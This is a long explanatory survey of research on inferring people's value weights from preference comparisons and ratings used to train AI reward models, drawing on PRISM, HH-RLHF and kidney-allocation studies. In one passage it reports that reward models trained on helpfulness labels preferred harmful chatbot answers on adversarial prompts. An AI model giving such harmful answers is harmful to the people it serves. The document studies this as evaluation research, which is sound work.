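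Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooled training ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response from the dataset, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour a compromise that few people want. In their example, one type of reader values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, a second values them at 4, 1 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. If the three types are equally common, short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, so pooled training ranks it first.

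An analyst who knows the groups can recover the average with a method from the same paper. The analyst asks one person from each group about every pair and keeps only the pairs on which they agree. In the opening example, both people pick A 25.6% of the time and both pick B 3.5% of the time. The odds among agreed pairs are therefore about 7.4 to 1, a log-odds of 2, which is the sum of 3 and −1. Dividing by the number of groups gives the average of 1. This method relies on the logistic curve having exactly the right shape, and it discards 71% of the pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the scores, which also uses the disagreements.

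### Telling lasting disagreement from noise

A 50% win rate can mean that people disagree, that each person wavers, or that nobody has a preference and the form forced them to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous choices can reveal about this. They score a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Each person has an average score on a given pair, which is what we would get by asking the same person many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

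- The average direction, μ, is the mean of these personal averages.
- Lasting disagreement, τ, is their variance from person to person.
- Hidden indifference, α, is how often people have no preference.

Suppose that people with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. A's win rate is then (1 + μ)/2, so the choices identify μ. They only limit the other two quantities:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

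Every combination within these limits fits the same win rate. At 61%, the average direction μ is 0.22, so indifference could account for anywhere from 0% to 78% of the answers, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The average direction measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much people cared. It is 0.22 for both of the populations above that produce 61%, even though their average log-odds have opposite signs.

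Two changes to the questions would separate the explanations. These are the predictions for three populations that all split 50/50:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice gives different answers | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the first two columns is always τ/2. In the opening example, two people chosen at random disagree on the pair (1, −1) 47.5% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 24.2% of the time. The gap is 23.4 points, so τ is 0.47. Asking people twice identifies only lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain identifies only indifference, so an analyst who wants to identify both needs both changes.

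The proof requires a person's two answers to the same question to be independent, apart from the influence of their stable tastes. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, an uncertain preference will look like a firm one. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data, where this can't happen. Still, asking MultiPref's raters the same question twice would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they disagreed about trade-offs or were only inconsistent on close calls.

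Disagreement between annotators is one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Another case is the question the annotator was answering. In HH-RLHF, some annotators picked the more helpful response and others picked the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined one 25%. A weight on harmlessness fitted to the combined labels would depend heavily on how many labels of each kind the dataset contained.

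Their proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of values for each response. The share of variation that the text could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect the mixture. But their definition of hidden context includes random error, so we can't tell from a low share whether people have different weights or are just erratic, as the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues would lead us to expect from anonymous pairs.

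Asking annotators to choose the best of three responses can reveal differences between populations that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of a population ranks a long answer first, a medium one second and a short one last, and the other half has the opposite ranking. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, but nobody in the first would choose the medium answer as the best of the three, while a third of the second would. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue for three-way comparisons for this reason in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a matching result for a model in which the values of responses follow a correlated normal distribution. In that model, best-of-three choices identify the averages and the correlations,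 but pairwise choices don't.

None of this identifies a particular person's weights. To do that, the analyst has to know which choices came from the same annotator, and that annotator has to judge enough different pairs to satisfy the rank condition alone. The task is easier if annotators share the same values and differ only in reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices linked by annotator then identify the shared reward and each annotator's relative reliability, apart from a constant and a possible reversal of every sign. It chooses the sign by assuming that most annotators are reliable.

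### Policy capturing

Psychologists have estimated individual people's weights for decades with a method called policy capturing. A person judges many cases whose features vary, such as job applicants with different grades and experience. The researcher regresses that person's judgments on the features, and the coefficients are the weights the person seems to have used. The researcher can then ask the person how much each feature mattered and compare the answers with the coefficients.

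The two sets agree only in part. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported this in 1971, and later studies found the same, according to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Poor agreement is usually taken to mean that people lack insight into their own judgments, but it could also occur if people judged inconsistently or if the researcher's features didn't match the qualities people had in mind. For example, someone who says that experience matters may mean good experience, while the researcher may have counted years.

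Chen and colleagues studied this question using PRISM, for which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models in late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to show how important they found various attributes. The analysis uses seven of these, including being factual, safe, creative and helpful. Participants then held a median of six conversations. In the first turn of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. After removing answers of one or two words, Chen and colleagues had 29,347 rated responses.

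Ratings carry more information than choices. Someone who rates three answers 90, 60 and 55 shows that the first gap is larger than the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that ordinary regression on ratings of each response's value recovers the average across people. If the two groups in the opening example could report their differences of 3 and −1 directly, the analyst would average them and get 1. Averaging assumes that everyone uses the slider in the same way, since a person whose ratings range from 10 to 90 influences the average more than one who stays between 50 and 70. Even so, PRISM is a favourable case for estimating weights.

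### What PRISM's participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were meant to approximate the attributes in the survey. For example, the stand-in for "factual and informative" was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words. The other five, including length, were features that the survey never asked about. They then fitted

rating = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect.

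The conversation effect absorbs everything that the answers to one prompt have in common, including the prompt's difficulty and the participant's mood. The weights therefore come from differences between answers that the same person rated side by side. The model effect absorbs each model's general quality. These are the weights they report for some of the features, in rating points per standard deviation:

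| Feature | Attribute it stood for | Weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not in the survey | 5.56 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of the answer to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 | 0.19 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | Not in the survey | −2.14 | 0.20 |
| Lists and headings | Not in the survey | 1.93 | 0.19 |
| Few defects, such as cut-off sentences | Coherence | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| Phrases urging caution | Safety | 0.05 | 0.16 |

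The weight on length is ambiguous here, as in other datasets, because a longer answer may also contain more content. PRISM's answers also had an unusual range of lengths. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and about 13% of the answers stop mid-sentence because they reached a limit. A preference for 20 extra words in answers this short is not evidence that people would want an extra page in a long answer.

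The weight on length also depended on the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. Even one person's weight on length is therefore an average over the kinds of requests that person made. The identity of the model and the position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

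### Stated priorities depend on the measure

If people know their own weights, those who call an attribute important should reward it more. Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with the participant's stated priority, so that the weight on attribute k for person i became

βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ,

where Sᵢₖ is how important the person rated that attribute relative to the other six. A positive γ means that stated priorities predict what people reward. Averaged over the seven text measures, γ was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. An auditor could easily have concluded from this that people don't reward what they claim to value.

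Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured the same attributes using the ratings participants had given their chosen response after each conversation. They used the ratings from half of the participants to calculate how factual, safe or helpful people found each of the 21 models, then tested the other half's priorities against those figures. The average γ was 0.93 (standard error 0.23). This means that, for example, people who cared more about safety gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people perceived as safe. An intermediate measure, which combined all twelve text features in the way that best predicted people's perceptions, gave an average γ of 0.42.

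The likely reason is that the text measures were poor. The use of phrases urging caution was almost unrelated to whether participants thought an answer was safe, and the count of figures and capitalised words was almost unrelated to whether they thought it was factual. Participants did think longer answers were more factual. The result of 0.09 is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, but better evidence that auditing weights with a convenient text feature is risky.

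The 0.93 is also limited because it describes whole models instead of individual responses, and people tended to see the same models as good on every attribute, with an average correlation of 0.92 between attributes. Chen and colleagues checked whether the result only reflected general quality. When they matched each priority with people's perceptions of a different attribute, the average γ fell to −0.06. When they removed general quality from the perceptions, the average γ was still 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08. Stated priorities seem to contain information about particular attributes, though less than 0.93 suggests.

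Participants' stated priorities barely predicted their weight on length, but more concrete statements did help predict it. Some participants wrote in their comments that they wanted shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length a smaller weight, even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Their rules for finding such comments missed about four requests in five, so the true relationship is uncertain. Still, a developer who wants to know someone's weight on length may learn more by asking about length than about "helpfulness".

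Participants also rated their reasons for choosing each favourite. These ratings were related to how well participants thought the answer did on the named attribute (standardised coefficient 0.55), but barely to the matching feature measured in the text (0.03). Participants gave both sets of ratings together after the conversation, so a halo effect may explain much of the stronger relationship.

### One person's weights from six conversations

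To test whether people differ, Chen and colleagues gave each participant a separate weight on each feature and estimated how much those weights varied across participants. They included a second component for variation between the same person's conversations, so that a temporary preference wouldn't count as a lasting one. They also divided each person's ratings by that person's usual spread, because people use the slider differently.

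Five of the twelve features showed lasting differences between people after correction for multiple tests, and the differences were clearest for length. The average weight for length on that scale was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal curve, as the model assumes, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal. A cruder method with fewer assumptions couldn't confirm the difference for length, so the finding depends on the model being roughly correct.

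It is much easier to show that people's weights differ than to estimate a given person's weights. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. This is consistent with the evidence of lasting differences, because the correlation was at most 0.044 even when they simulated participants with real differences of the estimated size. Three conversations contain too few responses to estimate anyone's weights. By a standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, it would take roughly 60 conversations per person before half of the variation in estimated length weights reflected real differences between people.

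The practical test was whether personal information improved predictions of which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a new conversation. A model with one set of pooled weights got 65.8% of pairs right. These are the changes from adding to it or replacing it:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add requests for shorter or longer answers and similar comments | +0.13 |
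| Add the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's own weights on the text features | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, applied to the text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Only the first of the two gains of 0.13 was clearly above zero, and with 12 comparisons even that could be chance. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings but didn't change which response ranked higher. The largest gain came from a better description of what people have in common.

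### A preference for paragraphs over lists

Annotator-specific weights did better on Community Alignment, where Movva and colleagues applied the features they had found in the text and gave each annotator a separate weight on each feature. Annotators differed most on whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. The standard deviation between annotators on this feature was 0.42, almost twice that of the next feature. Annotators as a whole strongly preferred bullet points, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

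They then estimated this one personal weight for annotators who had rated many conversations, using the pooled weight as a starting point. The effect of that starting point is easiest to see with numbers. If 18% of people fall on the other side of zero and the standard deviation is 0.42, the average weight on paragraphs is about −0.38. Suppose an annotator's own choices point to a weight of +0.4, with a standard error of 0.84. That standard error is twice the spread between people, so the personal evidence gets a fifth of the say and the pooled weight gets the rest:

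0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.38) = −0.22.

The model would keep giving bullet points to someone whose choices favoured paragraphs. With 16 times as much evidence pointing the same way, the standard error falls to 0.21, the shares reverse, and the estimate becomes +0.24. An auditor who took the first estimate as this annotator's own weight would be misled, because it mostly reflects the other annotators.

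With 16 conversations from each annotator, personalising this single feature raised the AUC of predictions by up to 1.1%. When there were few conversations, pairs that differed sharply in formatting produced larger gains than random pairs did. The result isn't directly comparable with PRISM's, because the datasets, accuracy measures and numbers of conversations all differ. But the contrast makes sense, because Movva and colleagues estimated one weight that varies a lot between people, while Chen and colleagues tried to estimate a whole set of weights from about a third as many conversations.

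### Personalised models two years later

Better predictions matter to users only if they lead to better answers. To test whether they do, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later for *PRISM-X*, and 530 took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had also learned from the participant's own ratings. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions.

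| Model | Participants' favourite first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all ratings, with personal adjustment | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on all ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the personalised model's lead over the ordinary model in ratings came from pooled training. The personal adjustment added 1.46 points out of 100, a statistically significant gain, but the difference between the top two models was not significant when participants ranked all four after talking to them. Both trained models owed part of their advantage to longer answers. Their first answers were about 50 characters longer than the ordinary model's, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The personalised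 model still had a significant lead over the ordinary one after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

The small benefit from personal adjustment doesn't show that people want nearly the same thing. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model can partly personalise too, because different people ask different questions and the model can learn which style suits each kind of question. Each participant had also provided only a handful of conversations to learn from. Changed tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. However, they were looking at their own words when they agreed, and their weights could have changed even if the description still fit.

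The personalised model would not reveal anyone's weights on truthfulness or helpfulness either. It gives each participant a set of numbers for how much to use each of several shared components, and it learns the numbers and the components together from the same ratings. The numbers are therefore as arbitrary as weights on objectives are when both are learned from the same choices.

PRISM-X also roughly measures how consistent people are. Participants both rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. Even perfectly estimated personal weights would therefore mispredict many choices. GPT-4o played each participant, using a written profile and the same conversations, and picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Across all participants, however, its rankings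 had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' overall popularity. Simulated users like the personas that Shen and colleagues relied on may therefore predict pooled preferences fairly well but be a poor guide to any particular person's weights.

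## Kidney allocation: choices made by rules of thumb

Each PRISM participant held about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights. Studies of kidney allocation collect hundreds of choices per person, and the researchers set every attribute. The weights are still hard to recover because people reverse their choices, simplify the problem, and sometimes care about things that no single comparison contains.

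Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In Study One, each patient had four attributes: decades of life gained from the transplant (0, 1 or 2), child dependents (0, 1 or 2), alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis (0, 2 or 4) and past serious crimes (0, 1 or 2). Participants judged 60 pairs a day on up to ten days over two weeks. Study Two had five attributes: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and obesity. The analysis covers the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers.

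### How often people reversed a choice

Participants saw six of the pairs every day, with the patients' sides and the order of the attributes shuffled. Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often each person gave their own most common answer to a pair, so the lowest possible score is 50%. In Study Two, the average was at least 99% on three pairs meant to be easy and between 86% and 88% on three meant to be hard. The figures for the hard pairs in Study One were between 90% and 95%, but only one of those pairs substantially divided the participants.

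In one of Study Two's hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in working hours and weight. Participants chose A 53% of the time, and the average person gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. I estimate from the published average and spread that a person asked this question twice would give different answers about one time in five.

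In two of the three easy pairs, one patient dominated the other, assuming that longer working hours and less obesity count in a patient's favour. People's near-perfect consistency on those two pairs is therefore no evidence about weights. Across all the repeated pairs, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer at least once.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On the pair above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Reversals were more common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar values (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in value), as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. This evidence is partly circular because the weights were fitted to the same choices, and if someone wavers between two patients, the fitted weights will tend to give those patients similar values.

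In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called the preferred answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better, although samples this small could produce that difference by chance. A person who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so these people may have been a little less consistent than the kidney participants were on hard pairs. But they could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

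### Models fitted on different days

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices on each day, then checked how often two models picked the same patient across every possible pair. For comparison, they simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without ever making a mistake. The rule compared the patients on one attribute at a time, in a set order, and chose on the first that differed. These are the average rates of agreement for logistic regression:

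| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different days | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people, all days combined | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different days | 90.3% | 89.3% |

Even the simulated participants' models made different predictions for about one pair in ten, because 60 choices are too few to estimate a model precisely. Real people's models differed on more pairs, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

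I think this conclusion is too strong. The simulated participants had no noise. A real person with fixed weights would still make some inconsistent choices, which would make the models differ more. A fairer comparison would simulate people who have fixed weights but reverse their choices as often as real participants do. The small gap between the first two rows is also misleading. The models of different people used up to ten times as much data, so estimation error lowered their agreement less than it lowered agreement between one person's daily models.

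### Twenty people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public as they chose between patients in three pairs, two of which came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard pairs. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or in some other way didn't give every unit of a feature the same weight. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average.

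Many people also ignored small differences. One person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and chose based on years of life gained. When a choice was difficult, eight people decided by a single prominent attribute and four gave the patients points. One of those four counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life should count for more.

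The interviewers then described five ways of deciding and asked how well each matched the person's own. Assigning weights and following if-then rules got the highest ratings, and many people said weights matched best. When asked what their weights were, they could say which attributes mattered more but not by how much. An analyst could use such a ranking to rule out some weights but not to calculate a trade-off ratio.

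People's explanations may not describe how they chose, and some interviewees confused their own method with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. Even so, several of the rules they reported conflict with fixed weights. One interviewee cared about a patient's dependents only if they were young, so the weight on dependents varies with their age. This violates the condition that a trade-off between two attributes doesn't depend on the others.

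### When a rule of thumb and weights make the same choices

Suppose each patient has three yes/no attributes: has dependents, would gain at least ten years, and has waited at least five years. One person looks at dependents first, then at years gained, then at waiting time, and decides on the first attribute that differs. The table gives all six kinds of conflict pair, apart from swapping the patients. Each difference is A minus B, and the last three columns show how far A's value exceeds B's under three sets of weights:

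| Difference | First attribute that differs | Weights (4, 2, 1) | Weights (100, 10, 1) | Weights (4, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | A | 2 | 90 | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | A | 3 | 99 | 2 |
| (0, 1, −1) | A | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | A | 3 | 91 | 3 |
| (1, 1, −1) | A | 5 | 109 | 5 |
| (1, −1, −1) | A | 1 | 89 | −1 |

Weights of (4, 2, 1) and (100, 10, 1) produce the same choices as the rule on every possible pair. So do any positive weights for which w₁ exceeds w₂ + w₃ and w₂ exceeds w₃. We therefore can't tell from noiseless choices whether this person weighs the factors at all or, if so, whether dependents count twice or ten times as much as years gained.

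Weights of (4, 3, 2) reproduce a different rule of thumb, which counts each patient's advantages and breaks ties by the most important attribute that differs. This rule disagrees with the first only on the last row, where two lesser advantages together outweigh the most important one. If we know the order of importance, only pairs of this kind provide more information about the weights.

Most sets of weights produce the same choices as the first rule. If the weights sum to one, the most important attribute outweighs the other two combined whenever its weight is above one half, which is true in three quarters of the triangle of possible weights. If people's weights were spread evenly over the triangle, 75% of people would choose exactly as if they decided on the first attribute that differed, even if everyone added up all three.

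Repeated choices could help if people make mistakes. With weights of (4, 2, 1) and a noise scale of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins 73% of the time at (1, −1, −1) and 95% at (1, −1, 1). Someone who follows the rule but clicks the wrong patient 5% of the time would pick A 95% of the time in both cases. But someone who occasionally checked the attributes in a different order would also pick A less often at (1, −1, −1) than at (1, −1, 1). The frequencies can therefore distinguish between specific accounts of the errors, but they can't establish whether the person uses weights.

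Choices reveal more about the weights when the attributes have more levels. Suppose A has dependents and B doesn't, but B is k steps ahead on years gained, so the difference is (1, −k, 0). Weights of (4, 2, 1) favor B once k reaches 3. Weights of (100, 10, 1) favor B only once k reaches 11, and the strict rule never favors B. If the person switches to B, the strict rule is wrong. If they still choose A at k = 5, a step on the first attribute must outweigh five steps on the second.

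Staying with A can never rule out all weights, because for any fixed number of levels, some weights are steep enough to reproduce the rule. Study One's attributes had three levels each, and weights of (27, 9, 3, 1) per level reproduce the rule there because 27 exceeds 2 × (9 + 3 + 1). Likewise, an analyst cannot rule out all weights for a traveller who takes the faster trip at every price offered.

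Using more than two levels of an attribute also makes it possible to test for thresholds. If every dependent carries the same weight, going from one dependent to two matters as much as going from none to one, but the second dependent adds nothing for someone who cares only whether there are any. Yes/no data can't distinguish these cases because they don't include the step from one to two. Unequal steps can also complicate the test for the strict rule. If extra years of life soon stop mattering to someone, that person may never choose B, however many extra years B would get, even though they would give up an advantage on dependents for a large enough gain on some other attribute.

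### Editing the attributes before adding them up

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built these simplifications into a model with two stages. In the editing stage, a function hᵢ converts the level of each attribute i into a number of points. The second stage adds up the points and turns the difference between the patients into a probability:

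P(A chosen) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]),

where σ is the logistic function and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' levels. A constant weight of 2 per dependent gives 0, 2 and 4 points for none, one and two dependents, while a threshold might give 0, 2 and 2. The functions are learned from each person's choices, and the only restriction on their shape is that the points must always move in one direction as the level rises. For real participants, the functions could also depend on one other attribute, so life gained could count only for patients without dependents.

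The tests used choices by 15 people from Study One and 40 from Study Two, along with five simulated people who followed rules reported in the interviews. Cousins and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on 70% of their choices and tested it on the rest. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
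| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Sum of smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model clearly outperforms a weighted sum only for the simulated people. Their rules are known, so this result is good evidence that the method can recover thresholds when they exist. One simulated person gave a point for having any dependents, a point for waiting more than six years and a point for the larger gain in life, with noise added to the total. The fitted functions rose at the correct levels for dependents and waiting time.

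The difference of at most one percentage point is no reason to conclude that real people edit attributes. Either model also had little room to outperform the other. Study Two's participants gave their usual answer to the repeated pairs 93% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the usual answer would be wrong on 7% of those choices.

A larger gap in accuracy would be evidence against a constant weight per level, but it wouldn't show that a person follows a rule. For one participant in Study One, the two-stage model was 78% accurate and the weighted sum was 76% accurate. The learned function gave many points for a first dependent and few for a second. This person may have checked only whether there were any dependents, or may have considered the exact number and felt that a second added little. Either process would produce the same function and the same choices. Cousins and colleagues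 note that, under their weakest assumptions, a person's choices can be divided into two stages in more than one way.

### Priorities about a whole policy

All of these models assume that what a person wants from one decision doesn't depend on the others. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows what happens when it does. Its running example is an automated rule for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups and the rule must choose which to spare. Someone might want the rule to protect their family, which it can do one case at a time, and also to share harm fairly between groups, which can only be judged over many cases.

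Suppose there are two equally likely cases, and each endangers groups a and b. The person has family in group a. They give a weight of 0.9 to sharing the harm evenly and 0.1 to protecting family. A policy specifies whom to spare in both cases, so there are four possible policies:

| Spared in case 1, case 2 | Even sharing | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| a, b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
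| b, a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| b, b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose this person is asked whom to spare in case 1. Even sharing favours sparing a if the policy spares b in case 2, and favours sparing b by the same amount if the policy spares a in case 2. A person who doesn't know what the policy does in case 2, and gives both possibilities equal weight, gets no guidance from even sharing. Only family remains, so they lean towards a in both cases. An analyst would infer a policy of always sparing a, which scores a total of 0.10, while the best policies score 0.95.

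The general theorem applies to any priority that, in every comparison, favours each option under exactly half of the possible policies for the remaining cases, and always by the same amount. Removing such a priority changes the choice probabilities only by a common rescaling, which the noise scale absorbs. In the example, the small weight on family makes the person look as if they care only about family and choose erratically. The true weight on even sharing could be anything from 0 to just below 1, and no number of single comparisons would narrow that range.

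The theorem requires an exact balance and someone who considers every possible policy equally. Participants might instead remember their earlier answers and even them out over 60 scenarios. Their wish for fairness would then affect the data, but a standard model would probably treat the alternating answers as noise.

A slightly unequal priority can be more misleading. In Flanigan and Si's example, someone wants recipient a to get slightly more than half of the goods. This person slightly favours a in each comparison, and the fitted model allocates everything to a.

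Annotators may have similar priorities for language models, such as wanting a chatbot to treat jokes about two religions alike. Whether it should tell a joke about one religion then depends on whether it would tell one about the other. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe such priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weights. This could correct the slightly unbalanced case, but in the balanced case the analyst would have to ask about whole policies.

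### Inner conflict and the "undecided" option

A person can also be torn over a single case. Flanigan and Si keep the evidence for each side separate instead of subtracting one from the other. Suppose someone has weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In one pair, the differences (A minus B) are (0.8, −1, −0.4), so the evidence is 0.40 for A and 0.38 for B. In a second pair, the differences are (0.1, −0.1, 0), so the evidence is 0.05 for A and 0.03 for B. The Bradley-Terry model treats the two pairs identically because A leads by 0.02 in both. In Flanigan and Si's model, the person is conflicted about the first pair and indifferent about the second.

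They analysed the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' interviews for signs such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of their three pairs. One person said they wouldn't sleep well after deciding.

What people do when forced to choose affects the estimated weights. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five attributes and 40 different sets of true weights, and fitted a standard model that ignores conflict and indifference. The simulated people chose normally except when they were conflicted or indifferent. The losses in the table are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst options:

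| How people settled a choice when torn or indifferent | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Used the most important attribute that clearly favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

A developer who needs good decisions on average could accept any of these. An auditor would have more trouble with the estimated weights, whose errors were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important attribute, the model overstated that attribute's weight by 0.13 on average, on a scale where all the weights sum to one. When they tossed a coin instead, there was no consistent bias towards that attribute. The simulated weights were mostly concentrated on one or two attributes, which probably made good decisions easier to learn than they would be for people with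 more balanced priorities.

Letting people answer "undecided" prevents this distortion and adds information. In the medicine example, an analyst needs many repetitions to establish that the annotator picks each response half the time at (1, −2). If the annotator answers "undecided" only for close calls, one such answer is enough to place the trade-off ratio near 2.

In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, a model that used undecided answers had an average loss of 0.03% after 25 questions. The loss was 1.2% for a model trained on forced choices, even though the simulated answers fit its assumptions exactly, and 1.8% for a model that discarded undecided answers. After 100 questions, the total errors in the weights were 0.014, 0.16 and 0.34 respectively, out of a maximum of 2. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference. Forced choices did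 better only when people were undecided about a very large share of pairs.

These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, and the algorithm chose the most informative question each time. Real annotators might press "undecided" to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Still, the result suggests that discarding close calls to clean data is risky. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only pairs with a "much better" answer for its models because the "slightly better" answers were less consistent. That makes sense for predicting clear preferences, but close calls are the best evidence of where a person's trade-off lies.

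### Choices that may express no preference

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotations express no preference at all. This differs from indecision, in which a person has reasons on both sides or sees that little is at stake. The paper draws on survey research dating back to Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

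Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They then examined the 44 pairs that had exactly the same prompt, response and model and a gap of at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled preference.

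The researchers looked only at pairs with large contradictions, so the 25 cases don't mean that 57% of all annotations are empty. They also relied on their own judgment that a greeting gives people nothing to prefer. PRISM's participants often rated several answers side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably score 100 next to poor answers and 10 next to good ones. This problem wouldn't arise in a choice between two fixed responses.

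Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One person rated two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a reactor's controls at 100 and 0. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since people who rate most prompts near 100 have little room to contradict themselves.

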